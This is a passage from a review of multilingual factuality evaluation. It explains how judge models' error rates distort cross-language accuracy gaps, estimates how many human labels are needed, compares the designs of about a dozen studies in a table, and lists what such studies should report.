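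*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also concludes that researchers need to validate both the judge and the way they prompt it in each language. Many researchers don't do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Eight did not directly check the judge, and three of those used it on low-resource languages. The count of 23 is generous because it includes a study that built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least needed.

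### How many labels are enough?

Lee and colleagues calculate that a scorer with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% needs about 200 labelled answers for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. This assumes a measured score of 30%, equal numbers of correct and incorrect labelled answers, and an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts.

Correcting Gemini's check of the Bengali biographies would require many more labelled facts. If native speakers labelled 100 randomly chosen GPT-4 facts, Lee's variance formula gives an interval of about ±21 points for the corrected Bengali score. The interval for the gap between Spanish and Bengali would be about ±28 points, wider than the false gap the correction is meant to remove. With 1,000 labels per language, the interval for the gap would still be ±9 points. Facts in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so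 the real intervals would be wider.

In this case, it would be better to skip the correction and use the native speakers' verdicts on those same 100 Bengali facts, which would give the true share directly, to within about ±3 points. The human verdicts barely vary because almost all the facts are true, whereas the scorer approves only slightly more than half of the true facts.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected automatic score beats the human labels alone. If a scorer is equally accurate on true and false facts, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, and even then it helps only when close to half the facts are true. They tested seven judges on human votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

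Automatic scoring still makes sense for testing many models in the same language, because a team can reuse its labels after checking that the scorer's error rates hold for a few of the models. Finding enough false facts will be the main difficulty. A random sample of 100 GPT-4 facts in Bengali would contain only two or three false ones, far too few to estimate an FPR. A team could label a weaker model's answers to find more, but the scorer may catch those errors more easily.

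### The studies side by side

The table compares the main designs. "Same items" means that every language has the same people, questions or claims, even though the answers differ.

| Study | Source of truth | Language of checking | Same items? | Human validation | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, GPT-4 | English Wikipedia | English, after translation | Yes | English biographies translated into the other languages | English level with Spanish and Swahili, ahead of Arabic, Korean and Chinese |
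| Vu and colleagues, one page | Native Wikipedia page | Native | No | Native speakers, on real answers | Spanish ahead of Bengali |
| Vu and colleagues, internet | Whole internet | Native | No | Native speakers, on real answers | Spanish and Bengali level, Arabic behind |
| Chataigner and colleagues, English source | English Wikipedia | English, after translation | Yes | English only | English ahead |
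| Chataigner and colleagues, native source | Native Wikipedia | Mixed, because the scorer often translated facts | Yes | English only | English further ahead |
| mFAVA | Native Wikipedia article | Native | No | Five languages, on passages with inserted errors | No link with resources (English not tested) |
| Thoresen and Smart | Passage given to the model | Native | No | None on real answers | English ahead, Icelandic far behind |
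| Park and colleagues | Wikidata | Native, with English instructions | Yes | Researchers could read only some of the languages | English ahead of Korean |
| Hupkes and Bogoychev | Answer key | Native and English | Yes, within each pair | People wrote and translated the questions | Local language usually ahead for the strongest models |
| Shah | Fact-checkers' articles | Native | No | Fact-checkers' verdicts | English far ahead with Llama, German slightly ahead with Qwen |
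| de la Fuente and colleagues | Official websites | Native | Nearly all | Analysts graded real answers, with a model's help | English ahead of Spanish |

The effect of the choice of source of truth is the best documented, because native speakers in Vu's study judged the same facts against both sources. Chataigner's comparison of sources is weaker evidence because the tools differed as well as the sources.

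In Multi-FAct, GPT-4's Swahili score was level with its English score, while in Chataigner's study low-resource languages were 24 points behind. Both studies translated the answers and checked them against English Wikipedia, so the source can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that they tested different models. Chataigner's average includes the Aya models, which had very large gaps, while LLaMA 70B had none. An average over several models may depend more on which models the researchers chose than on the languages.

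Spanish scores level with English in Multi-FAct but lower in the election study, mostly because of omissions, which Multi-FAct doesn't penalise. Hupkes and Bogoychev often found the local language ahead, probably because they chose local topics.

Shah's gaps are the hardest to compare with the others, because the mix of verdicts differs between languages and includes no supported claims.

The disagreement between mFAVA and the Icelandic results is unresolved because the two studies test different abilities and neither measured false alarms on real answers in each language.

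Only de la Fuente and colleagues had people grade real answers to nearly the same questions in every language tested. Their result is therefore the hardest to attribute to scoring errors, but it covers just two languages and one subject.

### What a study should report

Fiedler recommends that studies publish the judge's error rates with intervals and state whether the groups being compared share them. Yeom and colleagues add that multilingual studies should report the language of the question, the requested answer and the instructions to the judge, as well as the language the model actually used. Combined with the problems in the studies above, this gives a minimum for any claim that a model is less accurate in one language than in another:

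- The scorer's TPR and FPR in each language, with intervals and the number of human labels behind them. Native speakers should label real answers from the tested models, using the broadest source available.
- The gap before and after correction, with an interval that treats each answer as a unit instead of each fact. If the labels are too few for a stable correction, the study should give the gap in the human labels alone.
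- The share of true facts that the knowledge source lacks, by language.
- Whether the items are the same in every language, who translated them, and how many errors native speakers found in a sample.
- The number of refusals, irrelevant answers, answers in the wrong language and invalid replies from the scorer, and how the score counts each of them.
- The number of facts per answer, and the score without any length penalty.

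The human labels need not be expensive. If about 80% of the facts are true, roughly 500 independent labels per language are enough to estimate the gap between two languages to within five points. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to label an English biography of about 30 facts. Labelling five facts from each of 100 biographies would be more informative than labelling every fact in 17 biographies, but it would take longer because annotators would have to look up more people.

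A team that can't find annotators for a language can still publish its scores, but it should describe them as the output of a particular pipeline. When Gemini checked GPT-4's biographies, for example, it would have been correct to report that the Bengali answers scored 20 points lower against Bengali Wikipedia, but false to say that GPT-4 was 20 points less accurate in Bengali on those same facts.
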